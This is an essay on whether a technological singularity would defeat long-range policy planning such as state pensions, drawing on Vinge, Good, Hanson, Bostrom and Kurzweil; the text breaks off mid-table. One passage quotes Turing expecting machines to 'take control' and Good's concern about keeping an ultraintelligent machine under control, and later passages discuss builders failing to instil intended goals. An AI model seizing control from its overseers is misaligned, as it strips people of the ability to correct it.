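# Whether a technological singularity would make ordinary policy planning impossible

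## What the singularity claim says and what planning requires

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that earlier models of society stop working. Writers who expect one usually expect it to come from machines more intelligent than any person, human minds copied into computers, or people merging with machines. Some of them hold that nobody can foresee beforehand what will follow. Governments still plan policy by choosing public measures now for their expected effects years or decades later. If the singularity theorists are right, many of those measures may be designed for conditions that will not exist.

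Suppose a state promises a pension to a worker aged 25 in 2026. The worker pays contributions until 67, in 2068, and on living to 90 draws the last payment in 2091. The promise relies on guesses about wages, prices, investment returns and lifespans over 65 years. Now suppose a singularity happens in 2050. By then the worker has paid in for 24 years and drawn nothing, and the guesses describe an economy that no longer exists. Whether the contributions were wasted, and whether the state should stop planning so far ahead, may depend on which kind of singularity people have in mind.

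### Three claims under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg lists nine meanings of the term: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a shift to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the midpoint of an S-shaped curve where growth begins to slow, and infinite progress in a finite time. Sandberg adds that few people, if any, find the last one plausible. Most of the argument concerns accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon.

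The accelerating-change thesis holds that technological progress speeds up in a regular way, so that a forecaster can extrapolate the trend, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil has put dates on the result. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round faster or larger than the last. The philosopher Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that people now often use "singularity" to mean this. A prediction horizon is a date beyond which present knowledge supports no useful forecast. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) comes close to this meaning in describing "a point where our old models must be discarded".

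People often treat accelerating change, a prediction horizon and machines overtaking humans as a single claim, but any of them could hold without the others. Regular acceleration helps forecasters because it gives them a curve to follow. A prediction horizon can arise without acceleration. Sandberg describes a model of an ordinary market in which price and quantity adjust to each other in turn. For some supply and demand curves, the adjustments become chaotic, small errors about the starting state grow exponentially, and forecasts eventually become worthless, even though the technology has not changed. Machines could also overtake people without accelerating. If machine ability rises by the same amount every year from a very low base, observers may notice little until it passes through the fairly narrow human range.

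The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In his memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever accelerating progress of technology. Together with changes in how people live, this progress seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that the sentence was already in the draft Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in the last days of 1957. Ulam does not say which of the two mathematicians used the word. In that sentence he describes the end of life as people knew it, but does not address whether anyone could foresee what would come next.

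Von Neumann, whose conversation gave the singularity its name, left better evidence of his views on foresight. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that even modest technical changes transform political and social relations, that nobody can predict these transformations, and that most first guesses about them are wrong. His own suggestion in the essay that energy might be free within a few decades is an example of a wrong guess. Yet he still recommended a kind of planning. He insisted on looking beyond present problems to those of later decades. For safety he looked to "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made from day to day or year to year, and he thought it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe beforehand.

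The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The weak step in his argument is the assumption that the improvements would continue. Each one might be harder than the last, in which case they could slow and stop after a few rounds.

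Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978. Both dates proved wrong, but the argument does not depend on either. Good wrote that the machine would change society "in an unimaginable way", yet imagined robots causing unemployment, the end of disease causing overpopulation, and machines making political and economic suggestions to offset the problems they had caused. The only thing Good refused to guess was how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

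### Why the curve goes to infinity and the world does not

In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point where a quantity is no longer well defined, typically because it becomes infinite. Growth equations can produce such points, and a little algebra is enough to work out when.

Let x stand for the output of an economy, with x = 1 today. If output grows in proportion to its own size, then

dx/dt = ax,

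and the solution is x = e^(at), which is exponential growth. With a = 0.02 the economy grows by 2 per cent a year, doubles about every 35 years, and has a finite size on every date anyone cares to name. However steep its graph looks, exponential growth contains no singularity.

Now let output grow in proportion to its square:

dx/dt = ax².

Growth again starts at 2 per cent a year, but the rate is now ax, so it rises as the economy grows. Under this equation, 1/x starts at 1 and falls by exactly a, or 0.02, every year, reaching zero in year 50. In this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, x equals 1/(1 − 0.02t) and becomes infinite in year 50.

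| Year | Exponential: size | Hyperbolic: size | Hyperbolic: yearly growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | infinite |

The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and an endless series of doublings fits inside half a century.

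Sandberg uses an argument from the economist Michael Kremer to explain why a quantity might grow in proportion to its own square. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so if living standards stay at subsistence, population growth is proportional to the square of the population. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts a toy model of AI progress that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, computing speeds double in two years, and AI systems then take over the research behind the doublings. Because they now run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years.

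If dx/dt = ax^p, any p above 1, not just p = 2, gives a singularity at a finite date, year 1/(a(p − 1)). With a still at 0.02, p = 2 gives year 50, p = 1.5 gives year 100 and p = 1.1 gives year 500. This sensitivity to p makes the date hard to estimate from past data. After fifty years the curve with p = 1.1 has reached 2.87 and the exponential 2.72. That gap would be hard to detect in real economic statistics, yet only the first curve has a singularity. Ord makes the general point that no finite stretch of observed returns is enough to determine whether a process will blow up.

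By year 50, when the equation reaches infinity, it must have stopped describing the economy. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite; they expect the fit to fail some time before. This happened with world population. Several authors fitted it to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date and reported a good match, but Sandberg notes that the observed numbers have left the curve since 1970. Nothing in the equation indicated that this would happen. Sandberg compares such infinities to those in theories of gravity, which mark where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth model likewise implies that something the model leaves out will take over before that date, but the model can't be used to predict what that will be or whether it will be violent or dull.

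Each round of AI improvement takes time, because someone has to build the chips, run the training and test the result. Ord calls this the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the steps become. Capability could become infinite by a given date only if the generation time shrank quickly towards zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. Ord finds a different path plausible, in which growth starts out exponential at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over the work, settles into a much faster exponential at machine pace, and levels off at some high plateau.

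The pension plan still fails even if the economy never becomes infinite. The worker in the example retires in year 42, when the hyperbolic economy is 6.25 times its starting size and the exponential one is 2.3 times. An actuary who assumed steady growth would underestimate the size of the economy by a factor of 2.7. Pointing out that infinities are unphysical therefore does not answer someone who fears a large but finite burst of growth.

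### What a plan needs, and how it could lose it

A plan needs a goal, some options, some idea of what each option would do, and enough time and power to carry one of them out. For the pension, the goal is an income in old age. The options include paying it out of later workers' contributions, saving for it in an invested fund, and raising the retirement age. Someone has to judge how each would turn out, and the state must still be able to collect contributions and pay pensions in 2068.

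Planning requires less than a forecast. A planner has to rank the options, and can do so while knowing little about the conditions in which they will take effect. Even if nobody can say anything about effects after 2050, the planner can still rank the options by their effects before then, because the unknown later effects favour no option over another. A bridge that carries traffic from its second year does well in such a ranking, while a pension does badly because its costs come first and its benefits last.

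Even the pension would be worthless only if a singularity were close to certain. Suppose contributions cost C and the pension is worth B if no singularity comes. Suppose also, pessimistically, that it is worth nothing if one does. If the probability of a singularity before retirement is p, the pension is still worth having as long as p is below 1 − C/B. For a pension worth twice its cost, that threshold is one half.

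A singularity could defeat a plan in four ways, and they call for different evidence.

A singularity might make the effects of policy options impossible to foresee, which is the prediction horizon applied to policy. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) grants that if AI marks a singularity, familiar laws, trends and tools of governance could quickly become obsolete, but argues that history contains no true example of one. Writing, printing, the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet were all very disruptive, and institutions absorbed them all. That record is somewhat reassuring, but less so for a pension, because by Makrehchi's own account printing took decades to absorb, which is as long as the worker has. A singularity theorist will also reply that printing presses, unlike the AI they have in mind, could not design better versions of themselves.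 Makrehchi proposes that AI remains within the normal pattern so long as simple scaling models keep predicting how well AI systems perform. Passing that test would show that engineers can forecast AI performance, but not that anyone can forecast wages.

Change might outrun decisions, even if everyone could see it coming. In the hyperbolic example, the economy at least doubles in any two-year period from year 46 onwards, so a parliament that takes two years to pass a pension law would be designing it for an economy at most half the size of the one in which it takes effect. Von Neumann similarly worried that minor inventions in nuclear weapons might prove decisive in less time than it takes to devise countermeasures. This problem depends on how fast change comes. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online primer, describes a slow path on which people have fifty years to work alongside machines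 of roughly human ability and to build institutions. On that path, planning today has little point because there is time to leave it to later generations, who will do it better.

Planners might lose the power to carry out their plans. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that "at some stage" people should expect the machines "to take control". Good likewise promised that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Foresight does not help against this failure. A pension ministry could know exactly what was about to happen, have years to respond, and still find that nobody carried out its instructions any longer.

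Finally, the problem might disappear. If machines made food, housing and care nearly free, and the worker could get them, the pension would be unnecessary. This argument against planning conflicts with the first, which holds that no one can forecast life after the singularity. Anyone who tells the worker not to save because plenty is coming is making such a forecast. Solving one problem can also create another. In Good's version, the machines abolish disease, and planners then have to deal with overpopulation.

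## The 1998 dispute over whether the future becomes unknowable

Vernor Vinge, a San Diego State University mathematician and science fiction writer, made the best-known argument that nobody can foresee what follows superhuman intelligence. He presented it in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* published a slightly changed version that winter. In 1998, a group of philosophers, scientists and writers pressed him on the argument, and he retreated to a milder claim. Whether that claim should still worry someone planning a pension for 2068 depends on what the planner needs to know.

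### From faster thinking to an opaque wall

Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen. Engineers might build a computer that is awake and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network might "wake up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mainly on how steadily hardware had improved over the previous few decades. He was also more confident because any one of the four routes would be enough.

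Vinge then argued that the change would be fast. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. People can test ideas in their heads first, so Vinge reckoned they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such tests much faster still would outpace people by a similar margin. It could also design a still more intelligent machine, so that each improvement came sooner than the last. This adds an argument from evolution to Good's intelligence explosion. Vinge gives no equations, but Sandberg suggests modelling the idea as exponential progress in which new technology shortens the doubling time.

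Faster progress alone could bring the same future sooner, so Vinge's case for an unknowable future depends on minds that are better in kind than human ones. He called these strongly superhuman, and called minds that merely run faster than ours weakly superhuman. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he clearly thought it would not. If strongly superhuman minds differ from ours as ours differ from dogs', human models of the world will fail much as a dog's model of a city does. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this first. They had once been able to set such beings millions of years ahead, and now felt "an opaque wall across the future".

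The comparison with animals makes it plausible that the world would be very different after a singularity, but it does not show that people would be unable to foresee the differences. They would be unable to only if human understanding had a limit, as a dog's does. Vinge did not argue for such a limit in 1993, and he admitted that he had only analogies for what would happen in the months after the singularity.

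Vinge also made many forecasts. Before the singularity, he expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work until technological unemployment finally became real. Afterwards, he thought, humanity might die out, or minds of roughly human ability might survive as parts of larger ones. He believed that no law could prevent the singularity, because anyone who held back would let someone else get there first. Yet he also wrote that people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and he recommended research on teams of people and computers, such as letting these teams enter chess tournaments. That advice makes sense only if some starting conditions lead to better results than others and people have some idea which. Vinge acknowledged that although small things can set off an avalanche, it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

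### What total ignorance would do to planning

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea of a singularity, and 13 did, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied, and for two weeks that September he and the commenters debated the idea with anyone who wanted to join them on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints the comments of eight participants.

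The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for three different things: extremely fast technological progress, which he called verticality; the creation of superintelligence, meaning minds well beyond the human level; and unpredictability. He thought the first two could happen without unpredictability, which he considered a very strong claim. It means that people cannot know about the world after the singularity, not just that they know little. Bostrom argued that anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not anticipate how their actions would affect what came after.

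Ignorance of the future is a reason not to spend money on making AI development more careful only if that ignorance is complete, or very nearly so. A government that knows nothing about what will follow has no grounds for thinking the spending makes a good outcome more likely, so the spending seems pointless. But if it has reason to believe that care raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 51 per cent, the spending is worthwhile as long as it costs less than a hundredth of the difference in value between a good outcome and a bad one. If that difference is human survival, it would justify spending a great deal.

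Bostrom's argument shows what a believer in unpredictability has to give up, and a determined believer could give it up. The argument does not prove that anyone has even that much foresight. Some choices would remain even without it, since a person who knows nothing about life after the singularity may still want to delay it to have ten more years of life beforehand. Vinge did not accept the consequence. In his replies to the commentators, he hoped for a slow transition and called it "ever so much safer" than a fast one, which implies a prediction about what comes afterward.

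Two of the commentators quoted a related complaint by Anders Sandberg that many discussions ended with "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world", much as religious believers end a discussion by appealing to the will of God. He thought this also made people feel helpless. Sandberg was criticizing the vision of humanity turning into something wholly different, which he distinguished from a mere limit on prediction. Hanson used the complaint to criticize Vinge's word "unknowable", and added that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for attempting any analysis.

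The complaint that the claim is discouraging matters because people learn where forecasting fails by trying to forecast, but it isn't evidence that the future can be foreseen. Sandberg attempted a forecast in his own 1998 contribution. He asked whether accelerating technology would let one group pull far ahead of everyone else, and compared how fast new technologies appear with how fast they spread. The gap between groups stays small if technologies spread quickly relative to the rate at which new ones arrive, and widens if they spread slowly. In the 1980s, when almost nobody but the rich owned a mobile phone, Swedes nicknamed it "yuppie's teddy bear"; by 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one. A government can use this comparison to decide what to measure, though it gives no date and no figure for inequality.

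### Goldfish and fog

Vinge had compared people facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing people. Hanson objected that this ranks all minds on one scale, with each unable to understand those well above it. A goldfish does not understand people because it seems incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly, and Hanson attributed their success to combining general language with many practical skills. A mind with that general capacity can follow a sufficiently detailed explanation of a cleverer mind, even if it could not have worked the explanation out alone. Groups can also manage systems too complicated for any one member to grasp.

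Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made a similar point with computers. An old computer with little memory and a new one with plenty differ in how much they can process, but both differ in kind from a wristwatch. Sullivan saw no evidence that anything could surpass people in the way a computer surpasses a wristwatch.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a July 1998 message to the Extropians list, Hanson proposed using the existing sciences of mind to imagine "a zoo of possible minds", then asking which of them people would want to build and which would win out in competition. The details would be hard to work out, so predictions would fade into a fog of possibilities, as they usually do. If the future is obscured by a fog rather than a wall, planners can predict the near future more easily than the distant future, and better analysis could improve their predictions.

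Hanson's argument is weaker for planning than for philosophy because it depends on people having enough time. He believed that people could understand just about anything important "given enough of us and enough time", but a pension ministry has to decide by a certain date. If people need thirty years to understand a new kind of institution, and superhuman minds replace their institutions every five, the ministry will always understand them too late to use what it has learned, however general human reason may be.

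Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. One reason was that the conscious part of a human mind is probably a small part of what goes on in it. A superhuman mind might likewise have a top-level decision-maker not much deeper than a person, drawing on far richer unconscious processes. It would then resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which people can more or less imagine. Vinge now called it very credible that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress, and less knowable.

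Useful prediction might be possible even across a very large gap between minds. Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, pointed out that insects do rather well among people. A butterfly doesn't understand collectors, but it avoids some of them because it avoids large animals. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people. By analogy, people might predict the parts of superhuman behaviour that they can describe in their own terms, while missing most of the rest.

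The analogy is less reassuring about the butterfly's long-term prospects. Its rule about large animals may help it escape a net, but won't help when a farmer drains the meadow to plant wheat. The farmer is responding to grain prices and loans, which the butterfly has no concept of. People are far better placed than butterflies because they can ask questions and revise their models. Still, they could predict many things about superhuman minds and fail to predict the one that makes their plan unworkable.

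### How quickly the world would give way

With the word "unknowable" mostly set aside, Hanson (1998) moved the dispute to timing in *Singularity*, a message sent to the list on 7 September. He wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that their descendants might be very hard to imagine after another billion years of improving their technology. Vinge expected something comparable within a few years of the first superhuman machine, which is a far more radical claim. It is also the claim that matters for pensions, which are planned over decades.

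Hanson thought Vinge was assuming that progress speeds up in step with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. He objected that economic growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster over the twentieth century without much effect on growth. In his earlier comment, Hanson had also argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so further improvements get harder even as people get better at making them. For example, computers had made engineers more productive but had not made chips improve any faster.

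He also warned against confusing a jump in output with a rise in its growth rate. An economy of size 1 that grows by 2 per cent a year reaches 1.49 after twenty years. If smarter machines raise its output by an extra 50 per cent in the first year, it reaches 2.23 instead, but it still grows by 2 per cent a year after the jump. For growth to speed up, improvements have to keep leading to further improvements.

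Finney replied that computers might not affect growth until they passed a threshold, and that in 1998 their total power was perhaps still too small compared with that of human brains. Hanson agreed that this was plausible. But he estimated that if computing power kept growing at its existing rate after it came to dominate the economy, output would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. Over the 42 years between the worker's first pension contribution and retirement, such an economy would double 21 times and grow to about two million times its original size. Growth at that rate could make pension planning unworkable for most governments, even if it fell short of the singularity Vinge described.

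Max More, another philosopher, doubted that the world would change so fast and expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that the planet already had plenty of human-level minds, and they had not yet learned to make themselves much smarter, so there was no reason to expect the first human-level machines to do it at once. A superintelligence would still need money, experimental results, and the cooperation of people and organisations that work slowly. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise the way they worked.

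Vinge expected less resistance. In his reply to Sandberg, he predicted an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technology would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. More's evidence comes from machines that people had to install and learn to use, so it would be a poorer guide to machines that could do much of this themselves. Even those machines would have to wait for physical experiments to finish. More said that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences were at work and how far they outperformed people. His argument gives planners reason to expect some time to react, but no estimate of how much.

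During the open discussion Vinge sent the list a set of scenarios that he said were for planning purposes. They included no singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast transition; and a soft takeoff. He then ranked some more detailed versions by likelihood, which he called a foolish bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, followed by a future in which people never learn to manage complicated software and no singularity occurs. Hanson had hoped for something more definite to criticise. He concluded with some exasperation that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

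Vinge's vaguer position is more useful to a planner because he attached warning signs to it. He suggested watching whether programmers of very large systems kept to deterministic engineering or turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology. A turn to the biological methods would point towards a singularity. Engineers have since moved in that direction, and now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule. This is evidence against the scenario in which software complexity halts progress, but much weaker evidence about whether a takeoff would be hard or soft. Vinge's other signs were lasting unemployment caused by technology, and research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers. A ministry could check both in ordinary statistics.

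### Predicting the win without the moves

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that prediction does not require certainty, only that people consider some possible futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure of the result, but the available information indicated that Clinton was much more likely to win than Dole. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to deny that people could make useful predictions of this sort about a world with dominant machines, even if those predictions were less reliable than today's.

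Nielsen suggested starting with what superintelligent machines could not do. Physicists have strong reasons to believe that nothing can send a signal faster than light. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. A superintelligence would also face mathematical limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. No ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently. These limits are only as certain as the theories or proofs behind them, but they show that people can learn something about future technologies without knowing what those technologies will be.

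Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a short proof that nobody can consistently predict exactly what a superintelligence will do. Suppose a person could accurately predict all of its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. steven0461 (2012), in *Event Horizon Thesis*, records much the same argument in support of Vinge. However, the proof applies to specific actions, and Yampolskiy says it leaves room for forecasts that do better than chance.

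People can often predict the outcome of someone's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines watching Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, play a weaker grandmaster. An ordinary spectator cannot guess Kasparov's next move but can confidently expect him to win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn and yet be sure of arriving. In both cases the observer knows the goal and trusts the other person's ability to reach it. In 1998, Yudkowsky's position had been much closer to Vinge's, or had gone beyond it. He wrote then that neither evolution nor ordinary game theory would still be a basis for reasoning about life after the singularity.

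*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the point to AI. It argues that the smarter a system is, the harder it is to predict its exact actions, but the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal. This holds only for an observer who knows what the goal is.

A spectator who can predict that Kasparov will win cannot predict how many pawns will be left on the board, because Kasparov wants checkmate and will keep or sacrifice pawns to get it. Wages, tax revenues and pension funds might be like the pawns. Unless a superintelligence, or the people directing it, cared about them, they would be side effects of actions taken for other reasons. The method that predicts Kasparov's win would then be of very little use for predicting the quantities an actuary needs.

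Bostrom proposed a way to predict the first superintelligence's goal. Its human creators could influence its values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to fit those values. Forecasting the world after the singularity would therefore largely mean studying its creators. A forecaster could list the values that the most influential people were likely to hold when the superintelligence was built. Each set of values would define a track leading to the state of the world that best satisfied it, and history would probably settle onto one of these tracks.

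This assumes that the makers give the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that they might fail, but he treated failure as a serious mistake and did not explain how they would avoid it. If they do fail, forecasters would know that the machine is very capable but not what its goals are, so they would struggle to predict what it will do.

Even success would leave much of the planner's question unanswered. Bostrom accepted that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would best serve a given value, or to imagine what living in the resulting world would be like. Suppose the makers build in the goal of making everyone prosperous. This could be met by a world in which people earn high wages, or by one in which nobody works and everyone receives a generous grant. A pension scheme funded from wages would thrive in the first world but collapse in the second.

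Some of the participants' boldest predictions are also the least useful for public policy. Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, but that would not help with decisions such as setting a contribution rate. His suggestion that competing machines would follow economic rationality is more promising, and Hanson later used similar reasoning to forecast an economy of uploaded minds. Nielsen was not sure that people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, since forecasting them was already hard in existing society.

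His definition of prediction still makes the planner's task easier. An actuary can choose between pension schemes without knowing what wages will be in 2068. If the actuary has grounds for thinking that wages are more likely to collapse than returns on capital, a pension fund that owns shares looks better than a scheme that relies on later workers' contributions. Vinge's expectation that technology will cause unemployment suggests that wages might be more likely to collapse, but estimating the probabilities would require a model of how machines affect wages, and the exchange did not produce one.

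## Kurzweil's timetable and the 2007 study for the US Congress

Ray Kurzweil extrapolates from past trends to predict dates, whereas Vinge thought prediction would fail beyond the singularity. Kurzweil expects AI to match people by 2029 and the singularity to come around 2045, when he thinks people will have merged with their machines and will do most of their thinking on computers. The worker who joins a pension scheme at 25 in 2026 will be 28 on the first date and 44 on the second. A ministry that believed Kurzweil would have a timetable to plan by, and in 2007 an economist working for the US Congress published such a timetable.

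### From a trend to a date

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology is a form of evolution and that evolution speeds itself up. Each stage provides better tools for building the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster ones. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more useful, which raises its growth rate. Any single method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off near its limits. Kurzweil holds that a new method then takes over, so the technology as a whole keeps improving. By his count, this had happened at least four times in computing before 2001.

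To build his best-known trend line, Kurzweil took 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and worked out how much computing speed $1,000 would buy on each, after inflation. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years from then until 1966, and was doubling about every year by 2001.

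He then extended the curve and compared it with the brain's computing power. He assumed 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections, each performing 200 calculations a second, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and enough to match ten billion brains around 2049. Even if his estimate for the brain were ten times too low, these dates would slip by only a little more than three years, assuming computing power doubles every year.

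Kurzweil also gave a mathematical model. Let W stand for knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar is proportional to W. If computers add to this knowledge in proportion to their power, then dW/dt = kW, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, at rate g, the equation becomes

dW/dt = k e^(gt) W.

The growth rate is now k e^(gt), which itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It is faster than growth at any constant percentage rate, but still finite on every date. The model assumes that each extra calculation adds as much to knowledge as the one before, so it leaves out the possibility that improvements get harder to find.

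Kurzweil's later figures allow a rough test of the formula he fitted in 2001, which implies that computing power per dollar should have risen about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he put the rise since 2005 at about 11,200-fold, a doubling every sixteen months. That is very fast, but slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, so the growth rate has not kept rising. At the newer pace, making up the twentyfold shortfall would take a little under six years, so the timetable has held up better than the law behind it.

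Kurzweil acknowledged that fast hardware alone does not make a machine intelligent. In 2001 he thought scanning the brain and copying its design was the most promising way to get the software. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought nobody had any idea how to do this, and that Kurzweil expected accelerating technology to overcome the obstacles. He had also bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass as human in conversation by 2029. Engineers built today's leading systems by training them on data, so the sceptics were right about the method, though they look less right about the date. Kurzweil notes that the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus had been between the 2040s and 2050s, moved to 2029 by May 2022, and was later as early as 2026. He told Science Friday in an interview about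 the book that he was keeping both his dates.

He has also applied the law to progress in general, claiming that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. If the rate doubles every decade, the century would bring just under 15,000 years of progress, and further acceleration could account for the rest. CITP Blog's *How Much Progress?* called the figure wildly wrong while admitting uncertainty about what Kurzweil meant by progress. An actuary can use a forecast of computing prices but has no way to convert a "year of progress" into a wage or a lifespan.

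### A horizon that moves

Kurzweil gives two reasons for rejecting Vinge's wall. The first is that people can think abstractly enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. When he wrote his first book in the 1980s, he found it hard to see past superhuman machines, but by 2001, after twenty years of thinking about it, he believed he could.

The second is that people will themselves change. He expects them to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, which he associates with abstract thought, to computers elsewhere in the 2030s. The computers would at first give them thousands of times the capacity of their biological brains, and millions of times by 2045. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too large for people to comprehend at their present level of intelligence, and thinks their intelligence will grow quickly enough for them to adapt. On this view,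 the prediction horizon moves further into the future as people approach it.

This reassures only people who take part in the merger. Kurzweil granted in 2001 that unenhanced people could not keep up, and in 2024 that nobody can say with confidence what life after the singularity will be like. His timetable is therefore more useful for planning the years before 2045 than the years after.

In April 2003 Kurzweil presented part of the timetable to the Science Committee of the House of Representatives, which was considering a bill on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (Kurzweil, 2003), he said that machines were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part 1,000 nanometres wide would be about 32 nanometres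 wide twenty years later. He predicted that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. Factories would then make almost any product for pennies per pound, and medicine would keep people healthy indefinitely. Robots the size of blood cells, injected or swallowed, would spread throughout the brain and extend its memory and thinking.

Kurzweil predicted that by the end of that decade, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, and computers would disappear as separate objects. In 2010, people were instead buying smartphones and carrying more separate computers than before.

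If the rest of the predictions came true, people would stop ageing and a pension that would have stopped at 90 might never stop, though nearly free goods would make each year of it cheap. The ministry could include these changes in its calculations, which it could not do if the future were entirely unpredictable. But the scheme might go bankrupt if longer lives arrived ten years before cheap goods.

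Kurzweil's recommendations to Congress were modest. He thought existing safety rules were adequate for the nanoparticles already going into products. He suggested spending 3 to 5 per cent of the nanotechnology budget on the technology's ethical, legal and social implications, and wanted faster development of antiviral drugs. He supported guidelines against machines that could copy themselves in the wild, but thought it was too early to build specific defences against them. All of these measures could be sensible even without a singularity.

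### Five stages for Congress

The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (March 2007) took the idea further into official planning by including a "possible fifth" stage of nanotechnology, headed "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)" and citing Kurzweil. Joseph Kennedy, a senior economist on the committee's staff, wrote the study, which appeared under the name of Jim Saxton, the committee's ranking Republican. Kennedy took the first four stages from Mihail Roco, who had until recently chaired the government's nanotechnology subcommittee.

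The heading's start date of 2020 is 25 years before Kurzweil's date. Elsewhere Kennedy mentions futurists who expect life to change radically around the middle of the century, so 2020 is best read as the earliest date rather than a prediction.

| Stage and dates in the study | Some of its examples | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passive nanostructures, 2000–2005 | Clear sunscreen, stiffer tennis rackets, stain-resistant clothes | On sale on time |
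| Active nanostructures, 2005–2010 | Particles that find cancer cells and release a drug | A drug that fatty nanoparticles carry into liver cells reached US patients in 2018; COVID-19 vaccines used similar particles from 2020 |
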